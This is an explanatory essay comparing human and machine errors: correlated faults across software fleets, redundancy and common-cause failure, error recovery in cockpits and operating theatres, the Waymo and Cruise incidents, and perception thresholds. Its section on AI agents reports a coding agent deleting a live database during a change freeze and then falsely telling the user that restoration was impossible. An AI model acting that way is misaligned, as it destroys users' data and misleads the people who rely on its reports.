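Suppose a driver forgets to check the blind spot on one lane change in a hundred, and forgetting once has no effect on the next time. The probability of forgetting twice in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Now suppose that a car's software mishandles one road layout in a hundred, and that a commuter's route includes a new junction. Before the first trip, the probability that the software mishandles this junction is also 0.01. If it does so on Monday, however, it will do so on Tuesday, so the probability of an error on both days is 0.01 × 1, which is still 0.01. In general,

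P(two errors in a row) = *p* × *r*

where *p* is the probability of the first error and *r* is the probability of repeating it. For independent lapses *r* equals *p*, and for an error that is certain to recur *r* is 1. Real cases fall between the two. A tired driver's *r* is higher than *p*, and software can have an *r* below 1 because light and traffic are never quite the same twice.

The difference grows with the size of the fleet. If 1,000 human drivers go through the new junction, about ten of them will make the error, and there will rarely be fewer than four or more than sixteen. If 1,000 copies of the software go through it, there is a 99 percent chance that none will err and a 1 percent chance that all of them will. The average is ten errors in both cases, but the standard deviation is about 3 for the people and about 100 for the software. Emergency services and repair crews can plan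 for ten errors a day much more easily than for a thousand on one bad day. Fleets can also stop together, as robotaxis did in San Francisco when a power failure put out the traffic lights in December 2025, an episode that Lung and Carlson (2026) mention in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

Repetition also makes machine errors easier to find. A single test car driving through the junction would expose the software's error, whereas watching one person drive through safely would reveal almost nothing about the other 999. Engineers can then test a corrected version on the recording, but it is harder for them to know which junctions to test.

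The usual formula for how many miles a fleet must drive without a fatal crash to show that it is safe assumes that crashes are independent and happen at a steady rate. But one bad software release can raise the rate for every car in the same week, so a confidence interval calculated from last year's miles is too narrow for a fleet that changes its software every few weeks.

### Two channels and a shared cause

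Designers of critical systems usually duplicate them. If one flight computer has a 0.001 chance of failing during a flight and a second, independent one has the same chance, both fail on one flight in a million. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, but two computers in one aircraft share a power supply and a maintenance crew, operate at the same temperature, and often run the same program. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several copies fail together because of something they share. Flight 447 had three airspeed probes, and ice blocked more than one of them at about the same time because they were all the same design and in the same cloud.

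A simple way to include shared causes is to split each channel's failure probability *p* into a shared fraction, which engineers call β (beta), and an independent remainder:

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.0001 and the independent part is 0.0009², or 0.00000081. The total is about 0.0001, or one flight in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

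| Share of causes in common | Probability that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 |
| One in a hundred | 0.000011 |
| One in ten | 0.0001 |
| All | 0.001 |

Adding a third channel hardly helps when β is 0.1. It cuts the independent part to 0.0009³, which is less than one in a billion, but the probability of a shared cause stopping all three is still 0.0001. The last row of the table describes software errors in two computers running the same program. Both computers receive the same inputs and give the same wrong answer, so the second protects against a burnt-out chip but not against a bug.

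### What a different design can repair

The usual remedy is dissimilar redundancy, in which the second channel does the same job with different hardware, software or sensors. Fu and colleagues cite Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, which builds one model of the car's surroundings from cameras alone and another from radar and laser ranging. Glare that blinds the cameras doesn't stop the radar from working, so β falls.

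Fu and colleagues tested whether different driving programs can compensate for each other's weaknesses. They ran three of them (Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's openpilot) through the same simulated scenario. Even the more advanced programs had weaknesses, and switching to another program at the right moment, even a less advanced one, could have compensated for some of them. The result is encouraging but preliminary, because the researchers used only one scenario and left simulation and road tests of the method for choosing when to switch to future work.

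Choosing when to switch control between programs is difficult because different designs can disagree even when neither is wrong. Three identical computers given the same inputs should give the same answers, so an engineer can take a majority vote and treat the odd one out as broken. But one driving program might plan to pass a parked van on the left while a different program plans to pass on the right. Both plans could be safe, yet a vote would tie and averaging them would steer the car into the van. Fu and colleagues propose that each program check the others' planned paths against its own picture of the road. A separate component would combine these checks into a safety score for each program, and an arbiter would give control of the car to the program with the best score.

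Fu and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement from earlier work, in which the car drives only where both channels agree that the road is clear. This makes missed obstacles rarer. If each channel misses one obstacle in a thousand, and a tenth of those misses have causes that affect both channels, both miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000. But each channel also detects obstacles that aren't there, and either one can now stop the car. If each makes this mistake once in a thousand stretches of clear road, the car brakes for nothing nearly twice as often as it would with one channel, which carries its own risks on a busy road.

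Some shared causes of failure remain however dissimilar the channels are. In the design that Fu and colleagues study, all the channels share the steering and braking hardware, and the arbiter is a new single point of failure. Two teams who write separate programs from one specification will both reproduce its mistakes. Some situations are also hard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van at night, so two good programs may fail at the same moment even if they share no code.

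### One towed truck, two collisions

On December 11, 2023, a driverless Waymo in Phoenix came up behind a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was driving in the central turning lane, and the pickup hung out at an angle into the Waymo's lane. The Waymo's front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

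Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which US law requires, attributes them to the prediction software. The pickup's wheels were turned sharply, so it stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following in its track, and the software could mispredict its path. Waymo updated its cars between December 20, 2023 and January 12, 2024, and filed the recall on February 16, after five discussions with NHTSA.

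The filing estimates that 100 percent of the 444 vehicles had the defect. A recall for badly welded brackets might estimate 2 percent, because only some brackets came out wrong. The situation was probably exceptionally rare, as Waymo said, but once a pickup was travelling through Phoenix at that angle, the next Waymo behind it was far more likely to make the same prediction than that rarity would suggest. Two human drivers might also have hit the pickup one after the other, since it was partly blocking a lane, but only if they had two separate lapses or the same bad view of the truck.

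### School buses, before and after the fix

The school bus errors were harder to fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces them to two features that were reasonable on their own. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. This rule did not cause the errors until a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

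| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| September 22 | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall |
| December 11, 13 and 19 | Further violations in Austin |
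| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Further incidents in Austin |
| November 9, 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

The filing reports no collisions and 12 citations related to the behaviour, the last on November 14. Ten days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office sent Waymo an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), which mentioned a letter from the district listing 19 incidents in Austin. Some of the other seven may not have led to a citation, or may have had another cause.

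The district counted five violations between Waymo's letter of November 5 and its own memo of November 20, but these are weak evidence against the fix because cars were still receiving the update until November 17. The rollout can't explain the December violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed.

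The January 12 incident had a different cause from the one in the recall. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigators, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The assistant was a dissimilar channel, and the design let that channel's error override the car's correct decision to stop. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

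The incidents after the fix may therefore not all come from one persistent error. Some may come from the original conflict between features, some from other weaknesses in recognising buses, and at least one came from a remote assistant. NHTSA now has to determine which incidents had which cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

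Waymo also says its cars are safer around school buses than people are. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer said the cars handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week. If so, they behaved correctly in nearly all of them, and the fault was the elusive kind that appears only in a particular arrangement of bus, car and traffic. That would explain why a few hours in a parking lot didn't resolve the problem. Waymo may well be right that its cars are safer, but Austin's 7,000 violations can't confirm it without a count of the buses people stopped for.

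When cars share a program, the company that runs them can also use one car's error to protect the others. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 of its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). When a person drives into a flood, other drivers learn of it from the news, if at all.

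### Human errors that persist

People repeat errors too, when the error is in the plan rather than the action. A slip tends to end with the moment that caused it. A mistake, in Reason's sense, feels right to the person making it, so its cause persists and shapes how they interpret new evidence. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became so absorbed in a landing-gear light that they didn't notice the aircraft descending until it was about to hit the Everglades. Psychologists call this fixation. Plan continuation is the similar habit of sticking to a plan after conditions have changed, as the pilot did in the 2020 helicopter crash that killed Kobe Bryant, when he flew on into cloud.

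In such cases *r* is close to 1 for the person, just as it is for the software. On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one false sensor reading. A second pilot helps with fixation only if that pilot is not looking at the same light. Two people with the same training and the same misleading instruments have a nonzero β, and so do drivers who follow each other past a school bus. But a person's fixation usually ends with the flight or the shift, and a fixated crew doesn't pass its wrong idea to every other crew in the airline. A profession can still share a wrong rule for years if its schools teach it.

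### Machine errors that do not repeat

Sensor noise is the most common exception to the pattern of machine errors repeating. A laser sensor measures a distance slightly differently each time, and if the errors are independent, averaging *n* readings divides their typical size by √*n*, so a hundred readings cut it tenfold. Averaging does not correct a misaligned sensor, because its error is the same every time. For the same reason, checking for a pedestrian in many frames protects a car against a bad frame but not against software that never recognises that kind of pedestrian.

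Bit flips are also random, but a system's design can make them dangerous. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down by itself. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a short notice from the French accident investigators, reports that this lasted 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. ICAO's *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from the United Nations aviation agency, identifies the root cause as a weakness in the elevator and aileron computer that could let intense solar radiation corrupt critical flight data.

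The trigger was transient and would probably never strike that aircraft in the same way again, but the weakness was permanent and many other A320s had it. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that the fix might affect about 6,000 jets. Regulators were right to order action after a single event, because an upset that occurs once in many thousands of flights is unlikely for any one aircraft but would happen again across a fleet of that size.

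Language models, the programs behind chatbots, fit the rule less well than other machines. They calculate a probability for each possible next word and usually draw one at random, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Schneier and Sanders argue that the strangeness of these errors matters more than their frequency or severity. People's mistakes cluster at the edges of what they know, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. A language model, they wrote, errs at seemingly random times and on any subject, so it might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it is just as confident when it is wrong.

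They qualify this by noting that, although small changes in wording can change a model's answer completely, the wording of an opinion poll also changes how people answer. The essay's examples have aged, because models have become much more reliable on long problems since it was published in January 2025. It also presents an argument rather than measurements, and it uses "random" for two different properties. An error can be unpredictable, because nobody could have guessed which question would cause it, and still occur every time someone asks that question.

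Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which corrects errors that vary between attempts but not errors that repeat. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of answers wrong. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of three attempts is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.9 percent. If the model instead fails on the same 10 percent of questions every time, the majority is still wrong on 10 percent of them. If the errors are split evenly between the two kinds, three attempts reduce the error rate to about 5.8 percent, and no number of attempts will bring it below 5. An engineer can measure the split by putting each question to the model many times and counting how often the wrong answers recur. For errors that recur, asking a second model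 helps only to the extent that its errors have different causes, which may be limited because companies train their models on much of the same text.

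## How each recovers from its own errors

Whether an error does harm depends largely on what happens in the seconds or minutes after it. Recovery means that someone or something notices a problem, works out what is wrong, and corrects the error or limits its effects before harm occurs.

*Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) reprints a pilot's account of a crew correcting its own error on the way into Atlanta. The autopilot was following a radio beam towards the runway. The captain turned a knob to preset a heading in case they had to abandon the landing, and accidentally pushed it in, which made the autopilot hold the aircraft's current heading instead of following the beam. The aircraft drifted right. The other pilot saw on the glide-slope display that they should have been descending, checked the small window showing the autopilot's mode, and realised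 what had happened. That pilot disconnected the autopilot, started down and steered back. At that moment a controller called to say that they were drifting into the approach path of the parallel runway.

People need feedback to notice an error, and here it was poor. The crew had set the map to a 20-mile scale, too coarse to show a small drift, and neither pilot saw the mode window change. Diagnosing an error takes time, and the crew had some because they were still at 5,000 feet. Correcting it requires an action that still works. Steering back would have helped less if another aircraft had already been alongside. If nobody can reverse an error, someone may still be able to compensate for it, as when a surgeon who tears an artery clamps and repairs it.

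### Which errors people catch

In experiments, people usually catch most of their slips and fewer of their mistakes. In one of the classic studies reviewed in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998), Allwood (1984) asked 16 people to think aloud while solving two statistics problems. They caught 87 percent of their errors in carrying out a step, which are roughly Reason's slips, but only 52 percent of their errors in choosing a method, which are mistakes. Mistakes are harder to catch because the actions can go exactly as planned, whereas a slip usually shows in the result.

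Rizzo and colleagues found a less clear pattern in 1987 among 16 people searching a database. The participants made 1,277 errors and caught 1,097 of them, or 86 percent. In one set of tasks they missed 5 percent of their slips and lapses and 32 percent of their knowledge-based mistakes, but in the other they missed nearly equal shares, 16 and 18 percent.

Outside the laboratory, how well people seem to catch their own errors depends on who counts them. In 1990, Sellen asked 75 people to report every error they made during the day, and someone else had to step in for only 15.6 percent of them. This makes the participants look better than they were, because people can't report errors they never notice. In a 1962 hospital study by Barker, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. The investigators estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors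 a year, compared with 36 reports. The nurses had little feedback, because a missed dose leaves nothing to see and staff blame the illness when a patient gets worse.

For her own study, Alexander reviewed 1,091 reports about airline passenger flights that pilots had voluntarily sent to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. She found 245 that described a crew error and how someone detected it. Only 49 of the errors were slips, compared with 101 lapses and 94 mistakes. She concluded that pilots usually correct their own slips before anything worth reporting happens, while lapses and mistakes often need help from air traffic control.

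| Who caught the error | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made it | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| The other pilot | 26% | 16% | 22% |
| Air traffic control | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Other ground staff | 0% | 6% | 3% |

The table doesn't directly support the first half of that conclusion, because controllers caught most of the reported slips too, and the differences between the three kinds of error were not statistically significant. Alexander inferred from the small number of slips in the database that pilots correct their own. The inference is plausible and agrees with Allwood's experiment, but the reports can't confirm it, because a pilot who fixes a slip in two seconds has no reason to write to NASA. A pilot whom a controller has seen break a rule does have a reason, since reporting it can spare them a penalty. The share of errors caught by controllers is therefore probably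 much higher in the reports than in ordinary flying.

Pilots cannot catch some of their own errors. If a pilot mishears an instruction to descend to 8,000 feet, the aircraft will do what the pilot intends, and every cockpit check will confirm it. Only the controller, or a second pilot who heard the instruction correctly, can notice the mismatch.

Routine checks found 31 percent of the errors that the crews caught themselves, and alarms found 13 percent. Routine checks found nearly half of the lapses, which makes sense because forgetting to do something produces no event to react to, so only a scheduled check will find it.

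A second pilot helps, but less than one might expect from a cockpit built for two. The other crew member caught 19 percent of the errors in Alexander's sample. She expected this share to be lower in highly automated aircraft, where one pilot can type into the flight computer without the other seeing. But the other pilot caught the error in 26 of 121 reports from automated aircraft and in only 7 of 124 from conventional ones. Better displays of the target altitude may explain the difference, or the second pilot in automated aircraft might be catching errors later, after they have become worth reporting.

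In *Error Management Training*, Thomas and Petrilli (2004) asked 14 experienced airline instructors and check pilots how they handle errors. The pilots described expecting errors, cross-checking each other, and treating a vague feeling of discomfort as a reason to look again. Thomas and Petrilli think a crew should have few problems correcting an error once they have detected it. Detection is much harder. The paper cites observations of normal flights in which crews missed up to half of their own errors. Most cockpit errors have no consequences, so undetected errors are often harmless.

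### Compensating in the operating theatre

Heart surgery gives better evidence that recovery saves lives, because observers can record both the errors and what happened to the patient. *Human factors and cardiac surgery* (De Leval, 2000) analysed 243 operations by 21 surgeons to correct hearts whose two main arteries were the wrong way round, with a researcher watching and reporting on each one. Of the patients, 6.6 percent died, and 24.3 percent either died or had a near miss. Deaths were more common in operations with major events, which are failures that could threaten the patient's life. Appropriate compensation sharply reduced the risk of death, a result that chance alone would produce about three times in a thousand. The analysis adjusted for differences between patients, but surgeons who compensate well are probably better in other ways too, so their general skill may explain some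 of the benefit.

Small failures were also dangerous in large numbers. Bhat (2016), in *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery*, explains that teams usually don't notice minor events and so don't try to compensate for them. Their effects multiply, and a later analysis by De Leval's group found that these uncompensated events make it harder for a team to deal with the next major one.

Barach and colleagues studied 102 operations and found that teams compensated for 90 percent of both major and minor events, mostly by reacting to events rather than preventing them. Bhat reports averages of 1.2 major and 15.3 minor events per operation, while *Depicting adverse events in cardiac theatre* reports medians of 1.1 and 18.3. On either count, if uncompensated major events were spread evenly, roughly one operation in eight or nine would contain one. The 90 percent figure for minor events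 seems to conflict with De Leval's finding that teams seldom notice them, though the observers may have counted different things as minor.

A similar pattern appears in robotic surgery, where a robot carries out the movements of a surgeon at a console. *Association of skill and errors in robotic rectal cancer surgery* (2025) classed 82.4 percent of the surgeons' errors as minor "pre-errors". The most common were grasping the wrong structure and cutting in the wrong layer of tissue, and a frequent result was slight bleeding. The errors were still associated with how patients fared during and after the operation. This doesn't prove that small errors caused the poor outcomes, because a difficult operation could cause both.

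### The errors that remain

The comparison between people and machines depends on both how often they err and how often they recover:

unrecovered errors per hour = error rate × unrecovered share

Suppose a person makes ten errors an hour and recovers from 99.9 percent of them. That leaves 0.01 unrecovered errors an hour, or one every 100 hours. Suppose a machine doing the same job makes only 0.02 errors an hour but recovers from 40 percent of them. That leaves 0.012 an hour, or about one every 83 hours. The machine makes errors 500 times less often but leaves slightly more of them unrecovered.

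The person's result, however, is sensitive to small changes in recovery. If tiredness cuts recovery from 99.9 to 99.7 percent, the unrecovered errors triple. Raising the machine's recovery from 40 to 80 percent would cut its unrecovered errors by two-thirds. The 99.9 percent figure is also far higher than in the experiments, where people working without a colleague, alarm or checklist caught between 69 and 86 percent of their errors overall. A real rate near 99.9 percent would depend on such help.

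The relation also treats every unrecovered error as equally bad. Wiener and his colleague Curry had suggested that automation removes small errors but makes large blunders more likely. If so, counting errors would be misleading, because the fewer that remained would each do more harm. A later simulator study that Wiener took part in found no statistically significant difference in the severity of errors between crews flying a traditional DC-9 and crews flying its more automated relative, the MD-88. The study tested pilots using automation rather than machines working alone, so it casts doubt on the idea only for crewed cockpits.

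Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, use similar arithmetic to argue that robot designers should care more about recovery. If a person fails at a task 5 percent of the time and fails to recover from 5 percent of those failures, the task goes wrong only 0.25 percent of the time. They call this a simplified example and add that people often get several chances to recover. They conclude that comparing only the first attempts of robots and people understates how reliable people are.

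The conclusion is right, but the multiplication assumes that a failure leaves the chance of recovery unchanged. The cause of a failure often hinders recovery too. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin's own example is a robot in a nuclear glovebox, a sealed container for handling radioactive material. Poor lighting or a blocked camera could prevent the robot from identifying a sharp edge, and the same poor view could hide the tear that the edge makes in its protective sleeve. If *s* is the share of failures whose cause also defeats recovery, then

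P(task fails) = 0.05 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.05)

| Share of failures that defeat recovery | One chance to recover | Two chances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| One in ten | 0.73% | 0.51% |
| Half | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

When even one failure in ten defeats recovery, the task fails about three times as often as the simple multiplication predicts. A second attempt hardly helps, and no number of attempts can bring the rate below 0.5 percent. Allwood's participants missed 31 percent of their errors. Using that figure instead of 5 percent as the chance that recovery fails gives a task failure rate of 1.55 percent, even if people correct every error they notice. That is six times the original estimate but still much lower than 5 percent. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin don't measure how well robots recover, so their example can't show how far robots are behind people.

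### Machines that repair themselves

Computer memory recovers from some errors faster than any person could notice them. Error-correcting memory typically stores eight check bits for every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. If radiation flips one bit, the groups that contain it no longer match their check bits. Because each bit belongs to a different combination of groups, the mismatches identify the flipped bit, and the hardware flips it back.

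The method can correct only one flipped bit. If two flip, the hardware can detect the damage but can't tell which bits to change. If three flip, the mismatches can look the same as those from a single flip, and the hardware then changes a bit that was correct.

When a whole component fails, a system can switch to a spare, but only if a monitor detects the failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the main component fails on one flight in a thousand, the spare is equally reliable and independent, and the monitor detects 99 percent of failures. Both components fail on about one flight in a million, but the monitor misses a failure of the main component on one flight in 100,000, ten times as often. Improving the monitor would therefore help much more than adding a second spare.

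An automated car with no working backup can stop, reaching what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that the term means only a stable stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky state available. An aircraft in flight can't stop. On the road, stopping can create a new hazard. *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) describes how Waymo cars that froze during San Francisco's December 2025 power failure jammed major intersections. Designers therefore have a reason to make a car pull over rather than stop where it is, although this requires the car to move again.

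### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and then a driverless Cruise car in the next lane hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The times below are in seconds from the Cruise car's impact.

| Time | Event |
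|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane; braking now would avoid her completely |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph; the software classifies the impact as a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
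| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins against her body |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect, with the car already moving |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car slows |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car completed the first step of recovery by detecting that it had hit something, but it misdiagnosed the impact as a side collision. Its body blocked much of its laser sensors' view of the pedestrian at the moment of impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified them as part of a person. The car then pulled over out of traffic, as it was designed to do after a side collision, which was the wrong response.

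According to the investigators, the crash involved a functional insufficiency, not a hardware or software failure, so a spare computer running the same program would have chosen the same manoeuvre. The car's quick reaction made things worse, because it set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote assistant could see the scene. Koopman thinks that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help, and should not move until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, is clear. He also suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. That is speculation, but the jams of December 2025 show how strong such pressure could be.

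The wheel slip probably spared the pedestrian worse injuries, because without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software slowed the car because the car could no longer move accurately, but it did not identify the reason. This shows that a crude check on a different signal can limit harm even when the software fails to diagnose the problem.

One of the investigation reports conceded that an alert human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would have investigated before driving on. Zipper also thinks a human driver would probably have stopped. But the Nissan's driver, who braked only after hitting the pedestrian, then fled. People generally know enough to recover from a collision like this one, but they don't always use that knowledge.

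Every Cruise car had the flaw that caused the wrong diagnosis. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 affected units and software releases going back two years. Cruise stopped its driverless fleet on October 26 and developed an update that it said would have kept the car stationary. Recovery software runs only after something has gone wrong, so it gets far less use on the road than the software that steers the car, and Cruise found this flaw only after it had injured someone.

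### AI agents and actions nobody can undo

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, recover well from errors when they get clear feedback. A coding agent can run a test, read the error message, change the code and run the test again, many times in an hour. If the tests don't cover an error, nothing prompts the agent to look for it.

Language models can also miss errors that they are able to correct. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted identical errors either in a model's own answer or in the user's message, and measured how much less often the model corrected its own. Across 14 open models, this gap, or "blind spot", averaged 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3 percent, so the models evidently knew how to correct many of these errors but had failed to notice them. Tsui chose models without the later training in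 extended reasoning, where models practise checking their own work, so the 64.5 percent probably overstates the problem in current systems.

Noticing an error after acting is too late if the action can't be undone. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent made by Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent then told him that restoring it was impossible. He tried anyway, and it worked, but only because Replit had kept earlier versions. The agent's wrong diagnosis nearly prevented the recovery.

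Alexander's example of a design that tolerates errors is a word processor that keeps a backup copy in case the user deletes a file. The same approach suits agents, which can work on a copy, prepare a payment without sending it, or delay a deletion for a day. Physical work offers fewer such options. A robot can pick up a part it has dropped, but it can't put contamination back into a glovebox it has breached. When nobody can reverse an action or compensate for it, the checking has to happen before the machine acts.

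## What each can and cannot sense

Recovery starts with noticing the hazard, which requires light or a radar echo from it to reach the eyes or sensors. The person or machine then has to pick out the hazard, identify it and predict where it will go, and the brakes have to respond in time. People and machines tend to fail at different steps.

### How drivers miss what is in front of them

Human vision is sharp only in a patch about two degrees wide, roughly a thumbnail at arm's length. A driver builds a picture of the road by moving that patch about three times a second, and attention limits how much of the picture registers. In 2013 the psychologists Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla in the last set. Twenty missed it, and eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it.

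Crash investigators call the same thing on the road "looked but failed to see". For example, a driver searching for cars at a junction looks towards an approaching motorcycle and still pulls out in front of it. Inattention is a simpler problem, in which the driver's eyes or thoughts are elsewhere, such as on a phone. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can detect when they are looking at a phone, but not when they look at a motorcycle and fail to notice it.

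Few figures compare human and machine inattention. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) attributed 19.8 percent of about 35,000 human-driven crashes to "inattention or poor driving behavior", compared with 1.8 percent of 2,100 crashes involving automation. The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Police described the human-driven crashes, while companies filed most of the reports on crashes involving automation. Nearly half of the 2,100 also involved driver-assistance systems, which still require a person to watch the road.

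People are also slow. A car travelling at speed *v* needs a distance

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

to stop, where *t* is the reaction time and *a* is the braking rate. A surprised driver takes about 1.5 seconds to brake. If fog limits the view to 30 metres and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, that driver can stop within the visible distance only below about 28 mph. A machine that reacted in 0.3 seconds could do it at 41 mph with the same view.

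People are good at inferring what they can't see. A driver hears a siren before the ambulance is visible, feels the tyres lose grip on ice, and slows for a ball rolling into the street because a child may follow it.

### What cameras, radar and lidar add

A driverless car typically has cameras on all sides, all working continuously. Many cars add radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Cameras capture colours and signs but depend on light. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, though fog and heavy rain scatter the beam. Radar works well in fog, but its coarse outlines make it hard to tell a pedestrian from a post.

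All these sensors can be blocked. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, give the example of snow building up on a car until it covers a sensor and blocks a whole region of the view. The software can also fail, because it learns to recognise objects from labelled examples and may not recognise things that were rare or missing among them. A person who has never seen a stop sign with a sticker on it will still stop, but Fuchs and colleagues cite research in which a small sticker could prevent the software from detecting the sign.

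### Broken sensors and misread data

Engineers need to know whether a sensor failed or the software misread a good signal, because the two problems need different repairs. A cleaning jet, a spare camera or a monitor that detects the blockage can help with a blocked camera. None of these helps when the image is clear but the software misses a pedestrian in it. That problem calls for better software, more varied training examples, or a different kind of sensor whose data the software is less likely to misread in the same situation.

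Reflective clothing is an example of the second problem. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports a test of automatic emergency braking. According to the magazine Safety+Health, the researchers drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the track, with no road lighting and then with two levels of it, and changed the dummy's clothes between runs. Two of the three models hit the dummy on most runs. The institute concluded that clothes that make pedestrians stand out to drivers may hide them from the braking system. This matters for road workers, who wear such clothes for safety. Three models can't represent the market, and the institute has also found that such systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall.

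AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that in tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, the systems avoided none of the night-time collisions with pedestrians in 2019 and 60 percent in 2025. The tests also showed that high-visibility clothing at night helped some systems but caused others to lose the pedestrian completely.

A sensor can also fail in a way that produces a believable reading, as when a false sensor signal set off the Boeing 737 MAX's nose-down commands. A monitor that checks only for missing data won't detect this kind of failure, because it needs something to compare the reading with.

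### Phantoms and missed people

Perception software usually gives each object a score for how likely it is to be, say, a pedestrian, and the car brakes if the score is above a threshold. The scores for people and for harmless objects overlap, so every threshold produces some false alarms and some missed detections.

Suppose a fleet meets a million doubtful objects in a year, of which 1,000 are people and 999,000 are shadows, bags and reflections. Suppose also that the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless objects and on 4 for people. If the threshold is *t*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

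share of people missed = Φ(*t* − 4)

share of harmless objects braked for = 1 − Φ(*t*)

| Threshold | Needless stops | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 66,700 | 6 |
| 2 | 22,700 | 23 |
| 2.5 | 6,200 | 67 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 159 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 eliminates 94 percent of the needless stops, and passengers would notice the smoother ride within a day. The car also misses seven times as many people, but that might not show for months, because most doubtful objects are harmless and not every missed person is in the car's path. If a company reports only that phantom braking has fallen, readers can't tell whether it made its cars more dangerous by raising the threshold or improved the sensors. If better sensors moved the two curves 5 apart instead of 4, a threshold of 3 would give 1,350 needless stops and only 23 missed people.

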